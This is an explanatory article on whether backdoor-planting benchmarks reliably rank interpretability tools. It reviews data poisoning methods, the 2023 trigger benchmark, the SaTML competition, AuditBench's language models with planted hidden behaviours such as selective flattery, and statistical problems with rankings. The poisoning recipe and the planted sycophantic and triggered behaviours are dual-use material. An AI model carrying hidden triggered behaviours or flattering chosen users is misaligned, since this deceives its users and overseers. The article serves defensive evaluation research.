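# How reliable are rankings of interpretability tools based on planted backdoors?

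## How a planted backdoor tests an interpretability tool

An interpretability tool is a method for finding out why a neural network produces a given output. Some tools shade the parts of a photograph that most affected an image classifier's output. Others generate pictures that trigger a particular output, or search a language model for behaviours that rarely appear in ordinary conversation. To compare such tools, researchers plant a fault in a network, usually a backdoor, which is a behaviour that occurs when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. They score each tool on how well it reveals the trigger, average the scores over several triggers, and rank the tools. Researchers disagree about how much the ranking is worth, and much of the disagreement is about details of the test.

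### The missing answer key

Nobody can check whether a tool's output is correct on an ordinary network, because nobody knows which input features the network relies on. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gave this as the main reason evaluation was hard.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that trains a network to find cancer in X-rays. Many of the positive images come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner, so the network might use the tumour, the timestamp or both. If a tool highlights the tumour when the network used the timestamp instead, the tool is wrong, even though a radiologist would approve of the result. The highlighted image alone can't show which features the network used.

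*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the label from those that influence the network's output. A correct explanation has to match the network, even when the network relies on features irrelevant to the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) goes further and calls the right explanation for real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined". The network surely uses something, but it is hard to establish what. The natural test is to remove a feature and watch the output, and removing part of a photograph means putting something else there, which can itself disturb the network.

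Researchers can score a tool without an answer key, but the methods have known flaws. One is to check whether the tool's explanations agree with human judgement, which shows only that they are plausible. Another popular test deletes the features that the tool scored highest and checks whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails on a network that answers "yes" when either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting one doesn't change the output, so the test marks the first feature deleted as useless.

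Planting a backdoor avoids these problems by reversing the order of work. The researcher decides what the network will respond to, trains it to respond to that, and only then applies the tools.

### Planting the backdoor and checking it

The technique comes from computer security. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the risk that a customer who pays someone else to train a network could get back one that passes the customer's tests but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen. Interpretability researchers borrowed the attack because whoever plants a backdoor knows what there is to find.

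The work starts with the choice of a trigger and a target label, which is the wrong answer that the trigger should produce. One of Gu and colleagues' triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and it was to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs. Next comes data poisoning: the researcher puts the trigger into some of the training images and changes their labels to the target. For a patch this is arithmetic on pixels. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, who tested attribution tools on 36 backdoored image networks, write it as

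x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ holds the trigger's pixels, and M is a mask. In the simplest case, M is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, so the trigger's pixels replace the image's in that region and the rest of the image is unchanged. The mask also serves later as the answer key.

A trigger can be a patch, a style applied to the whole image, or an everyday object such as a fork. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses all three kinds in its benchmark of 12 triggers. For the object triggers, Casper and colleagues relabelled photographs that already contained the object. The network then trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned data in the usual way. The poisoned share can be tiny. For each patch trigger, they poisoned one image in 3,000.

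Before testing any tool, the researcher has to check that the backdoor works. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the two usual measures in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target label. The clean accuracy drop is how much less accurate the backdoored network is on ordinary inputs than a benign one. With the yellow square as the trigger, Gu and colleagues' network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. A picture of a bomb worked on more of the stop signs (94.2%) but lowered clean accuracy further, to 87.1%.

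These checks matter because a network can do well on doctored data without learning what the researcher intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both carried information about the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an answer key that included the centre would have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier dataset, where dogs and birds each had their own background. Its creators took the background to be the right explanation, but a network trained on that data scored well when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal.

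A working backdoor is better evidence of what a network relies on than accuracy on a doctored dataset. If the network classifies a stop sign correctly without a sticker but as a speed-limit sign with one, the sticker caused the change. The test doesn't show which part of the sticker mattered, though. In some images, Lin and colleagues restored the original pixels across the area a tool had highlighted, which covered nearly the whole trigger, and the few remaining trigger pixels still produced the wrong label. An answer key that covers the whole trigger may therefore include more than is needed to produce the wrong label, and a tool that highlights only the decisive part loses marks for it.

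### What each kind of tool gets and gives back

An attribution method takes a network and one input and returns an importance score for each part of that input. Occlusion, for example, covers one region of an image at a time and records how far the output falls. The score of region j is f(x) − f(x without j), where x is the image and f is the network's confidence in its answer. In a backdoor test, the input already contains the trigger, so the tool only has to locate it.

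Researchers score the result mechanically. Lin and colleagues draw one box around the area the tool highlights and another around the true trigger, then divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the trigger is a square 40 pixels wide and the tool's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 800 pixels and cover 2,400, for a score of 0.33. Casper and colleagues instead correlate the tool's map with the trigger's mask, pixel by pixel.

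Feature synthesis methods have a harder task because they are not given an image containing the trigger. They start with the network and, in Casper and colleagues' set-up, the target label. They then construct images that push the network towards that label, and something resembling the trigger may appear in them. Knowing the target label helps considerably, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar network wouldn't know it. To score the images, Casper and colleagues showed them to people and asked which of eight candidate triggers they resembled. The score is the share of people who chose correctly, and random guessing would average 0.125.

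With language models, the flaw is more often a hidden behaviour, and an auditing tool is any technique that a human or AI investigator can use to look for it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 variants of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the behaviours are nearly always on, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in a certain context, much as a backdoor is activated by its trigger. For example, one variant gives purely positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. "Planted flaw" is the wider term that covers both sorts. The researchers also checked the variants, and each one showed its behaviour more strongly than the model did before training.

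The investigator in AuditBench is a language model. It questions the target model, uses whatever tool it has, and finishes with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeat this 16 times for each target and tool, and the score is the share of runs that succeed. Since the investigator can always chat with the target, the tool's contribution is the gain over an investigator with chat alone. The investigator may also ignore the tool. One tool lets it give the target raw text to continue, outside the chat format, but the investigator never called this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A low score can therefore mean that the tool is poor, or that it is good but the investigator didn't use it.

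A score of 0.5 means something different for each kind of tool. It might mean that an attribution method's output had an overlap of one half with the trigger, that half the people surveyed identified the trigger from a feature synthesis method's output, or that an auditing tool succeeded in eight of sixteen runs. Rankings make sense only among tools tested on the same task and scored the same way.

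### From single scores to a ranking

A result from one trigger is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test with others. Some also repeat the training, because a single run may be unusual. Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks for each setting and averaged over them. A trial is one test of one tool on one planted flaw in one network. Researchers put the results in a score table with tools as columns and planted flaws as rows, as Lin and colleagues do. The mean of a column is that tool's aggregate score, and tools are ranked by these means.

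Here is an invented table with two tools and four triggers.

| Trigger | Tool A | Tool B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Blue disc | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Marble texture | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Watercolour style | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Tool A ranks first by 0.05, but that lead may not be meaningful if the scores vary widely from one trigger to the next.

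The usual measure of such movement is the variance, which is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. Tool A's variance is 0.167 and tool B's is 0.003, because A is excellent on patches and nearly useless on textures and styles, while B is mediocre on all three. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and dividing it by the square root of the number of scores gives the standard error. The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically shift if the researcher drew a new set of triggers of the same size from the same source. This estimate assumes that the triggers are drawn independently.

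A ranking depends on one tool's lead over the other, so the lead needs a standard error. Both tools faced the same triggers, so it makes sense to calculate this from the paired differences in the last column. Their mean is 0.05, which is A's lead. The differences deviate from that mean by 0.35, 0.25, −0.35 and −0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.37, and dividing by three gives a variance of 0.123, or a standard deviation of 0.35. Dividing the standard deviation by two, the square root of the number of triggers, gives a standard error of about 0.18. With only four triggers, the standard 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly −0.51 to 0.61, which is compatible with either tool being far better. Without the red square, B leads by 0.07.

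Pairing often does more good than this. When some triggers are hard for every tool, the scores rise and fall together, and subtraction removes the shared part. Correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it enters the variance of the difference like this:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × correlation × SD(A) × SD(B)

where SD is the standard deviation. The correlation between A and B is 0.99, about as high as it can go. Yet pairing lowers the standard error only from 0.21 to 0.18, because B's scores hardly move and there is little in them to cancel A's swings. Imagine instead a tool C that scores exactly 0.05 below A on every trigger. It has the same mean as B and trails A by the same amount, but the paired differences are all identical and their standard error is zero. The averages alone can't tell the two situations apart.

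Each cell also has its own uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with the uncertainty across triggers. Casper and colleagues had 100 people answer for each tool and trigger, which keeps the standard error of a single cell at or below 0.05. A thousand people would bring that under 0.02, but would not reduce the variation across triggers when a tool works on patches and fails on styles.

People draw four conclusions from tables like this one. The simplest is that the tool with the highest average score is probably the best choice. Some accept the ranking only for the triggers and networks tested. Others describe the tools without ranking them, calling A good on patches and poor on styles. The most sceptical think planted flaws are too unlike natural ones for the ranking to apply to natural ones.

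## The case for ranking tools by average score

Picking the tool with the highest average score is reasonable if the average is a better guide than ad hoc evaluation, even if it is imperfect. According to Casper and colleagues, most papers on interpretability tools evaluate them ad hoc. If the inventors of each tool choose their own tests, readers can't tell from their papers which tool is better.

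### Why backdoors make a good shared test

Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Stephen Casper, who led the work on the 12-trigger benchmark, why he tested tools on backdoors rather than on something else, such as whether they help predict how good a language model will be at mathematics. His main reason was that a researcher who plants a backdoor already knows what a tool should find. Backdoors are also convenient because the researcher can choose almost any trigger, and plenty of existing tools already try to show which features make an image classifier give a certain output. Few tools attempt to predict mathematical ability.

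The task also resembles debugging. An ordinary test set can't expose a fault that depends on something absent from the test images, and people want interpretability tools largely to find such faults. Some planted flaws closely imitate natural ones. Casper and colleagues trained their network to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. As they point out, any network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, will learn to associate forks with food. The planted association differs mainly in linking forks to an unrelated label.

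Researchers test every tool on the same backdoors in the same network, so no tool gets an easier set of triggers. The test also takes little work to repeat. Casper and colleagues note that some earlier tests of attribution methods required researchers to retrain the network, train several networks or build a special dataset. With planted backdoors, researchers train one network once and can then try any number of tools on it.

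Averaging also makes sense when someone has to choose a tool before knowing which flaw a network has. If flaw k turns up with probability qₖ, and a tool reveals it with probability sₖ, the tool's overall chance of success is the sum of qₖ × sₖ over all the flaws. With 12 possible flaws and no reason to expect one more than another, each qₖ is 1/12 and the sum is the tool's mean score. This assumes that the flaws in the test represent the ones people will meet. But anyone who rejects equal weights has to propose others, and it isn't obvious how to choose them.

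Finally, a shared score gives researchers something to improve. Casper told Filan that researchers in image classification and reinforcement learning had made a lot of progress by trying to beat common benchmarks, and that he hoped for the same in interpretability. His 2024 MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, blames the lack of clear and consistent criteria for slow progress towards tools that work in practice. Casper would rather have a toolbox than a single winner. But someone with a week to inspect a network has to start with one tool, and he conceded to Filan that a bloated toolbox, in which nobody knows which tools are good, makes safety work more expensive.

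### The 2023 benchmark

Casper and colleagues planted all 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They drew each target label at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained the network for two passes over the poisoned data. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four triggers were patches 64 pixels wide, pasted into images 224 pixels wide. The researchers varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred the edges, so that the network couldn't just learn to associate sharp edges with the target label. Four were styles. The researchers used software to redraw whole photographs with the look of a jaguar's coat, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The last four were everyday objects. The researchers used an object detector to find photographs that contained a fork, apple, sandwich or donut, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 for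 each object.

Half of the patch and style backdoors worked on any image. The other half, which used the green star, strawberry, jellybeans and wood grain triggers, each worked only on images of one class. For example, the green star made the network label wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put the trigger into images of other classes without changing their labels.

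They tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own:

- TABOR comes from computer security, where its inventors used it to recover triggers a few pixels in size.
- Feature visualisation adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The "target" versions use the output neuron for the target label, and the "inner" versions use neurons one layer earlier. Each comes with two ways of encoding the image, Fourier (a sum of waves) and CPPN (the output of a small drawing network), which makes four tools.
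- The adversarial patch method starts from a random patch and adjusts it until the network gives the target label wherever the patch appears.
- RFLA-Perturb, short for "robust feature-level adversaries", makes patches by adjusting the internal values of an image generator, so the patches tend to look like objects.
- RFLA-Gen, one of the new tools, retrains the generator itself and can then produce many different patches.
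- SNAFUE, the other new tool, makes patches as RFLA-Perturb does and then looks through a collection of photographs for those that the network represents most similarly.

Each tool produced 100 images for each trigger, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that showed the images from all nine together. Each survey went to a separate group of 100 people so that nobody could learn a trigger from one tool's images and recognise it in another's. Participants answered one eight-option question per trigger and an easy extra question to catch people who weren't paying attention. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the trigger, so a rough resemblance wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

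Casper and colleagues report the following scores. The second column shows how often the backdoor worked on validation images, and the others show the share of people who identified the trigger.

| Trigger | Backdoor success | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | Target CPPN | Adv. patch | Inner CPPN | TABOR | Inner Fourier | Target Fourier | All nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
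| Smiley (patch) | 95.8% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Clownfish (patch) | 93.3% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Green star (patch) | 98.0% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Strawberry (patch) | 92.0% | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Jaguar (style) | 98.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
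| Elephant skin (style) | 100% | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Jellybeans (style) | 96.0% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Wood grain (style) | 82.0% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Fork (object) | 30.8% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
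| Apple (object) | 38.7% | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich (object) | 37.2% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Donut (object) | 42.8% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Mean | | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

RFLA-Perturb has the highest mean score of any single tool, while the two Fourier tools score no better than the 0.125 expected from random guessing. The mean paired difference between RFLA-Perturb and target Fourier is 0.36, with a standard error of 0.11. If the triggers were independent draws, the 95% interval would run from 0.11 to 0.60. This comparison favors the benchmark because it takes the top and bottom tools after the results are known, but it still suggests that the benchmark can be used to separate useful tools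 from useless ones.

First place is much less certain. RFLA-Perturb leads RFLA-Gen by 0.06, and a single question could account for that. RFLA-Gen's images for the fork showed something like a pile of spaghetti with grey stripes behind it. Participants chose "bowl", and only one in 100 answered correctly. If 73 had, RFLA-Gen would have come first. Casper told Filan that he would probably have answered "fork" himself, because he knows to look for stripes, and these resembled tines.

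The participants were English-speaking adults who do online piecework, and the survey didn't explain how the tools worked. Casper thinks informed users could probably score at least as well. But the ranking might be different for informed users, because expertise may help more with some tools than with others.

### The style triggers nobody found

Casper and colleagues conclude that no tool succeeded on the style triggers. The average score over all nine tools and four styles is 0.14, barely above random guessing. A few scores are higher, notably TABOR's 0.45 on jellybeans. But they say TABOR's images were essentially random noise, and they suspect the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others.

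The low scores support this suspicion. In five of the 36 combinations of tool and style, nobody chose the right answer. If 100 people guess at random among eight options, the probability that none of them is right is 0.875¹⁰⁰, or about one in 600,000. So the unhelpful images seem to have drawn people to particular wrong options, and on another question a useless image could just as easily draw them to the right one. The effect on the ranking is small here. Replacing TABOR's three high style scores with the chance score of 0.125 lowers its mean from 0.18 to 0.13 and leaves it in seventh place.

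A more serious objection is that the researchers may have planted some triggers badly. If the network barely learned a backdoor, even a good tool could fail to reveal it, and the score would reflect the planting. The success rates are strong evidence against this. The style backdoors worked between 82% and 100% of the time but stayed hidden. The object backdoors worked only 31% to 43% of the time, yet their average score was 0.40, higher than the 0.33 for patches. The fork backdoor was the weakest of the 12, but 98% of the people who saw RFLA-Perturb's images identified it.

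The object questions offered words as options and the other questions offered pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trigger type from the effect of quiz format. The object backdoors may also be stronger than measured. Casper told Filan that the object detector was imperfect, and if it reported a fork where there was none, the network would be marked wrong for not answering "cicada". Neither point explains why backdoors that worked almost every time remained hidden.

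The design of the tools is a better explanation for the low scores on styles. Most of the tools produce a patch or an object, whereas a style covers the whole image. TABOR's inventors built it for triggers confined to one area, and Casper and colleagues had to loosen its settings before it could alter an entire picture. People may also be unable to recognise a style from synthesised images, however good the tool, in which case the low scores reflect the survey as much as the tools.

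### Attribution methods against an edge detector

The same benchmark includes a separate test of 16 attribution methods. Casper and colleagues used only the patch triggers, which have a definite location to compare with a tool's map. They planted the same patches in a second network, the older VGG-19, and ran every method on 100 images containing a patch.

The baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in an image. It has no access to the network or its backdoor. If a method's maps match the trigger no better than these outlines do, there is no evidence that the method extracted anything from the network.

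Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and Shapley value sampling, were modestly better than it on average. Filan called it embarrassing that these tools couldn't locate a cartoon smiley face.

This is a good argument for a common test. Occlusion is one of the simplest attribution methods, and Casper and colleagues knew of no earlier debugging test of attribution methods that had included it. Without a shared comparison, a researcher might well have passed over it for something more sophisticated. But a compact square patch suits a method that works by covering regions, and Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is weaker on small features, large features and sets of features.

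Casper pointed out to Filan that attribution methods can only help someone who already has images containing the trigger, and that person might do better to just look at the images. He added that attribution has other uses, such as checking whether a hiring system based a decision on an applicant's race. A ranking of tools for debugging isn't evidence of how well they work for those other uses.

### The SaTML competition

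If a shared number guides research, people should respond to it by building better tools. From September 2023 to March 2024, the benchmark's creators ran a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* listed a total prize pool of $8,000.

The competition's first challenge was to beat the existing record, which its web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, put at 49%. That score came from the survey that showed all nine tools' images together, and the best single tool scored 47%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly credits the 49% to the best method tested in 2023. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers surveyed 100 people about them. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a modified version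 of RFLA-Gen.

The way the entrants changed their methods is the best evidence that the benchmark guided work. Filan had pointed out a basic difficulty with feature synthesis: a network answers "dog" mostly because of dogs, so a tool that looks for inputs labelled "dog" should produce dogs, even if the network also has a backdoor leading to that label. According to Casper and colleagues' competition report, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow ran into this problem and changed their method's objective to bring out subtler features. Yun's team and another, led by Hayden Moore, penalised images that looked like the target class. These were sensible ways to address a real weakness, and each team could check whether its change worked.

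Some of the improvement may not carry over to practice, though. Yun's team also compared the backdoored network with a benign one. Angus Nicolson did the same with TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures and ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. This works well when a clean counterpart is available, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar network may not have one.

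Casper and colleagues report that, across the 2023 tests and the competition, at least one method helped people find every patch and object trigger, but style triggers remained hard to find.

In the second challenge, entrants had to find the secret triggers for four more object backdoors in the same network. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. Casper and colleagues later revealed the triggers.

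| Secret trigger | Target label | Backdoor success | Entries that found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Correct answers here are more impressive than in the survey because there was no list of eight options, so an entrant with useless images was unlikely to guess "chair". The results also give another reason to doubt that tools fail because backdoors are weakly planted. Four of the five entries found the chair backdoor, which worked less than a fifth of the time, while two missed the potted plant, the strongest of the four backdoors.

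Yun's team and Nicolson found all four triggers. Moore's team found three, as did Tagade and Rumbelow. Hieu Minh Nguyen, using SNAFUE, found only the spoon. For the backdoor that led to "punching bag", he guessed boxing gloves, which looks like the problem Filan described.

Four trials are hardly enough to separate the tools. Suppose a tool finds any given trigger of this kind with probability p, independently of the others. It then finds all four with probability p⁴. The exact 95% interval excludes values of p so low that a result at least this good would have a probability below 2.5%. Solving p⁴ = 0.025 gives p = 0.40, so four out of four is compatible with any success rate from about 40% to 100%. For three out of four, the lower limit solves 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025 and the upper limit solves 1 − p⁴ = 0.025, which gives an interval from about 19% to 99%. One out of four is compatible with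 anything from about 1% to 81%, so SNAFUE's single success is consistent with its average of 0.77 on the four object triggers in the survey.

Comparing the entries trigger by trigger also fails to establish their order. Yun's team beat Nguyen on three triggers and tied with him on the fourth. If the two entries were equally good, each trigger on which only one succeeded would be equally likely to favour either, and all three would favour the same entry with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Even if one entry had found all four triggers and another none, the probability would have been 12.5%, so no result on four triggers could have met the usual 5% standard. Different people also operated the tools, which may explain some of the gap between the entries.

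## The case that a ranking covers only the triggers and networks tested

The 2023 benchmark used only 12 triggers, though the competition's second challenge used just four. The benchmark collected 1,200 answers about each tool. An opinion poll of that size is usually accurate to within about three percentage points, but asking more people about the same 12 triggers doesn't help much in estimating how well the tools do on triggers in general. Psychologists have argued for half a century about the same problem in studies that use samples of words or faces.

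### Words and faces

DeBruine and Barr (2021) illustrate the problem with a deliberately silly hypothesis, that the faces of people born on odd-numbered days differ from those of people born on even-numbered days. If a researcher tests it by having 100 people rate one face of each kind, one face will almost certainly get higher ratings, since any two faces differ. With 100 raters, the difference will probably be statistically significant. Another 100 people would probably rate the faces the same way, but the difference comes from the two faces chosen, not from birthdays. Adding raters would make the researcher more confident that birthdays matter, even though the study would still compare only two faces.

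Herbert H. Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, named this mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. An experimenter comparing nouns with verbs has to pick particular nouns and verbs. Clark argued that these words are a sample of the words the experimenter could have used, just as the participants are a sample of people. In statistical terms, the words are a fixed factor if the conclusion concerns only those words, and a random factor if they stand for a larger set. The fallacy is to treat them as fixed and then draw conclusions about language in general.

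Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often the usual tests would report an effect that didn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that counted only the variation between participants, or only the variation between items, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with the usual 5% error rate. Tests that counted both kinds of variation were very conservative when there was little of it, so they could miss real effects.

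In an example from seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), an effect of repetition was significant when the test accounted for variation only among participants, and marginally significant when it accounted for variation only among items. When the test accounted for both, the effect was not close to significant (p = 0.195).

Clark's critique profoundly influenced research into language and memory, according to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. Other fields were slower to respond. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), writing almost four decades after Clark, complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that researchers who showed people photographs of Black and white faces seldom accounted for the faces being only a sample. They recommended mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and the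 variation between stimuli together. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same criticism of brain-scanning studies. Most researchers would object to comparing five very different people with five others, yet many compare equally small and varied sets of stimuli.

Tal Yarkoni extends the argument beyond stimuli in *The generalizability crisis*. Researchers also generalise over tasks and research sites, and few count those as sources of error either. Yarkoni argues that they then draw sweeping verbal conclusions that have no meaningful connection to their statistics.

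By this argument, anyone who plants 12 backdoor triggers and draws a conclusion about triggers in general has sampled triggers, so the margin of error should include the variation between them.

### What cancels when two tools face the same triggers

A standard reply to Clark seems at first to defend the benchmark. In Schuurman's summary, Raaijmakers and colleagues argue that it is enough to count participants if the experimenter carefully matches the items across conditions. Much of the bias comes from one condition happening to get easier items, which matching prevents. The 2023 benchmark matched its triggers perfectly, because every tool was tested on the same 12.

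This deals with one of the two ways in which triggers affect a comparison. To see the other, write the score of tool A on trigger j as a sum of four parts:

s(A, j) = a + d(j) + i(A, j) + e(A, j)

Here a is tool A's average over all triggers of the kind in question, and d(j) is how much easier or harder trigger j is for tools generally. The tool-by-trigger interaction, i(A, j), is how much tool A gains or loses because of how well trigger j suits it. The judging error, e(A, j), arises because a different group of people would have answered slightly differently.

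Now subtract tool B's score on the same trigger:

s(A, j) − s(B, j) = (a − b) + [i(A, j) − i(B, j)] + [e(A, j) − e(B, j)]

The difficulty of a trigger, d(j), cancels when tools are compared on the same triggers. Wood grain was hard for nearly every tool in the benchmark, with an average score of 0.08, while the clownfish patch averaged 0.47, but that gap can't favour one tool over another. The interaction between tool and trigger doesn't cancel, because it differs between tools. RFLA-Perturb scored 0.98 on the fork and RFLA-Gen scored 0.01, but on the strawberry RFLA-Perturb scored 0.10 and RFLA-Gen scored 0.69. Better matching wouldn't have changed this, because both tools were already tested on the same triggers.

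The variance of the lead follows in three steps. Let V be the variance of the interaction and W the variance of one person's answer. Two independent interactions, one for each tool, contribute 2V to the variance of the difference on a single trigger. If each tool has its own group of K judges, their errors contribute another 2W/K. Averaging over J independent triggers divides the whole by J:

Var(lead) = 2V/J + 2W/(JK)

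More judges shrink only the second term, whereas more triggers shrink both.

### The 0.05 bound

Casper and colleagues give 0.05 as the upper limit on each score's standard error. They can set this limit because each answer is either right or wrong. If a share p of people would answer correctly, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With 100 people, the standard error is therefore at most the square root of 0.25/100, which is 0.05.

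This is correct but covers only the choice of judges, and a reader could easily mistake it for the ranking's margin of error.

The formula gives the standard error of a lead. With W at its maximum of 0.25, J = 12 and K = 100, judging alone contributes 0.020. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, then V is 0.04 and the interaction contributes 0.082. The variances add, so the total is the square root of 0.020² + 0.082², or 0.084.

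| Triggers | Judges per tool | Error from judging | Error from interaction | Standard error of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| 12 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

An infinite number of judges would improve the standard error by 0.002. Twelve more triggers would improve it by 0.024.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, describe the same limit in terms of power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. When everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises power only toward a ceiling below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and may be low. In the illustration above, if one tool is truly better by 0.10, the benchmark has about a 22% chance of detecting this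 at the 5% level, and unlimited judges would raise that chance only to 23%.

In tests of auditing tools, repeated runs take the place of judges. More than 16 runs per target would give a more precise estimate of how well a tool does on AuditBench's models, but those models would still cover only 14 planted behaviours.

### How much the tools' scores really vary by trigger

The standard deviation of 0.2 was an assumption, but we can estimate it from the published scores. If there were no interaction and no judging error, each score would equal the tool's mean plus the trigger's mean minus the mean of the whole table. For RFLA-Gen and the fork, this gives 0.42 + 0.44 − 0.29 = 0.57. The actual score was 0.01, which leaves −0.56 unexplained.

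Repeating this for all nine tools and 12 triggers gives 108 such remainders. Their squares add up to 6.21, and dividing by (9 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 88 gives a variance of 0.071. Judging error accounts for only about 0.001 of this. The rest corresponds to an interaction standard deviation of about 0.26, which is larger than the illustration assumed and gives a typical lead a standard error of 0.11.

Casper and colleagues also observed that the methods succeed or fail on particular triggers "in ways that are difficult to predict", though they did not quantify this.

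Results vary among patches as well as between patches and styles. With target CPPN's images, 97% of people identified the smiley face and 73% the green star, but only 1% identified the strawberry. Wells and Windschitl (1999) say that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever the examples may differ from one another.

The next table gives two 95% intervals for each of five leads. The first treats the 12 triggers as fixed, so it allows only for judging error, which it sets to the maximum. It also assumes that one person's answers to different questions are independent, which they may not be. The second treats the triggers as a random sample and uses the variation in the paired differences.

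| Comparison | Lead | Interval for these 12 triggers | Interval for triggers of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFLA-Perturb over RFLA-Gen | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | −0.23 to 0.35 |
| RFLA-Perturb over SNAFUE | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
| RFLA-Perturb over target CPPN | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Target CPPN over inner CPPN | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| RFLA-Perturb over target Fourier | 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.60 |

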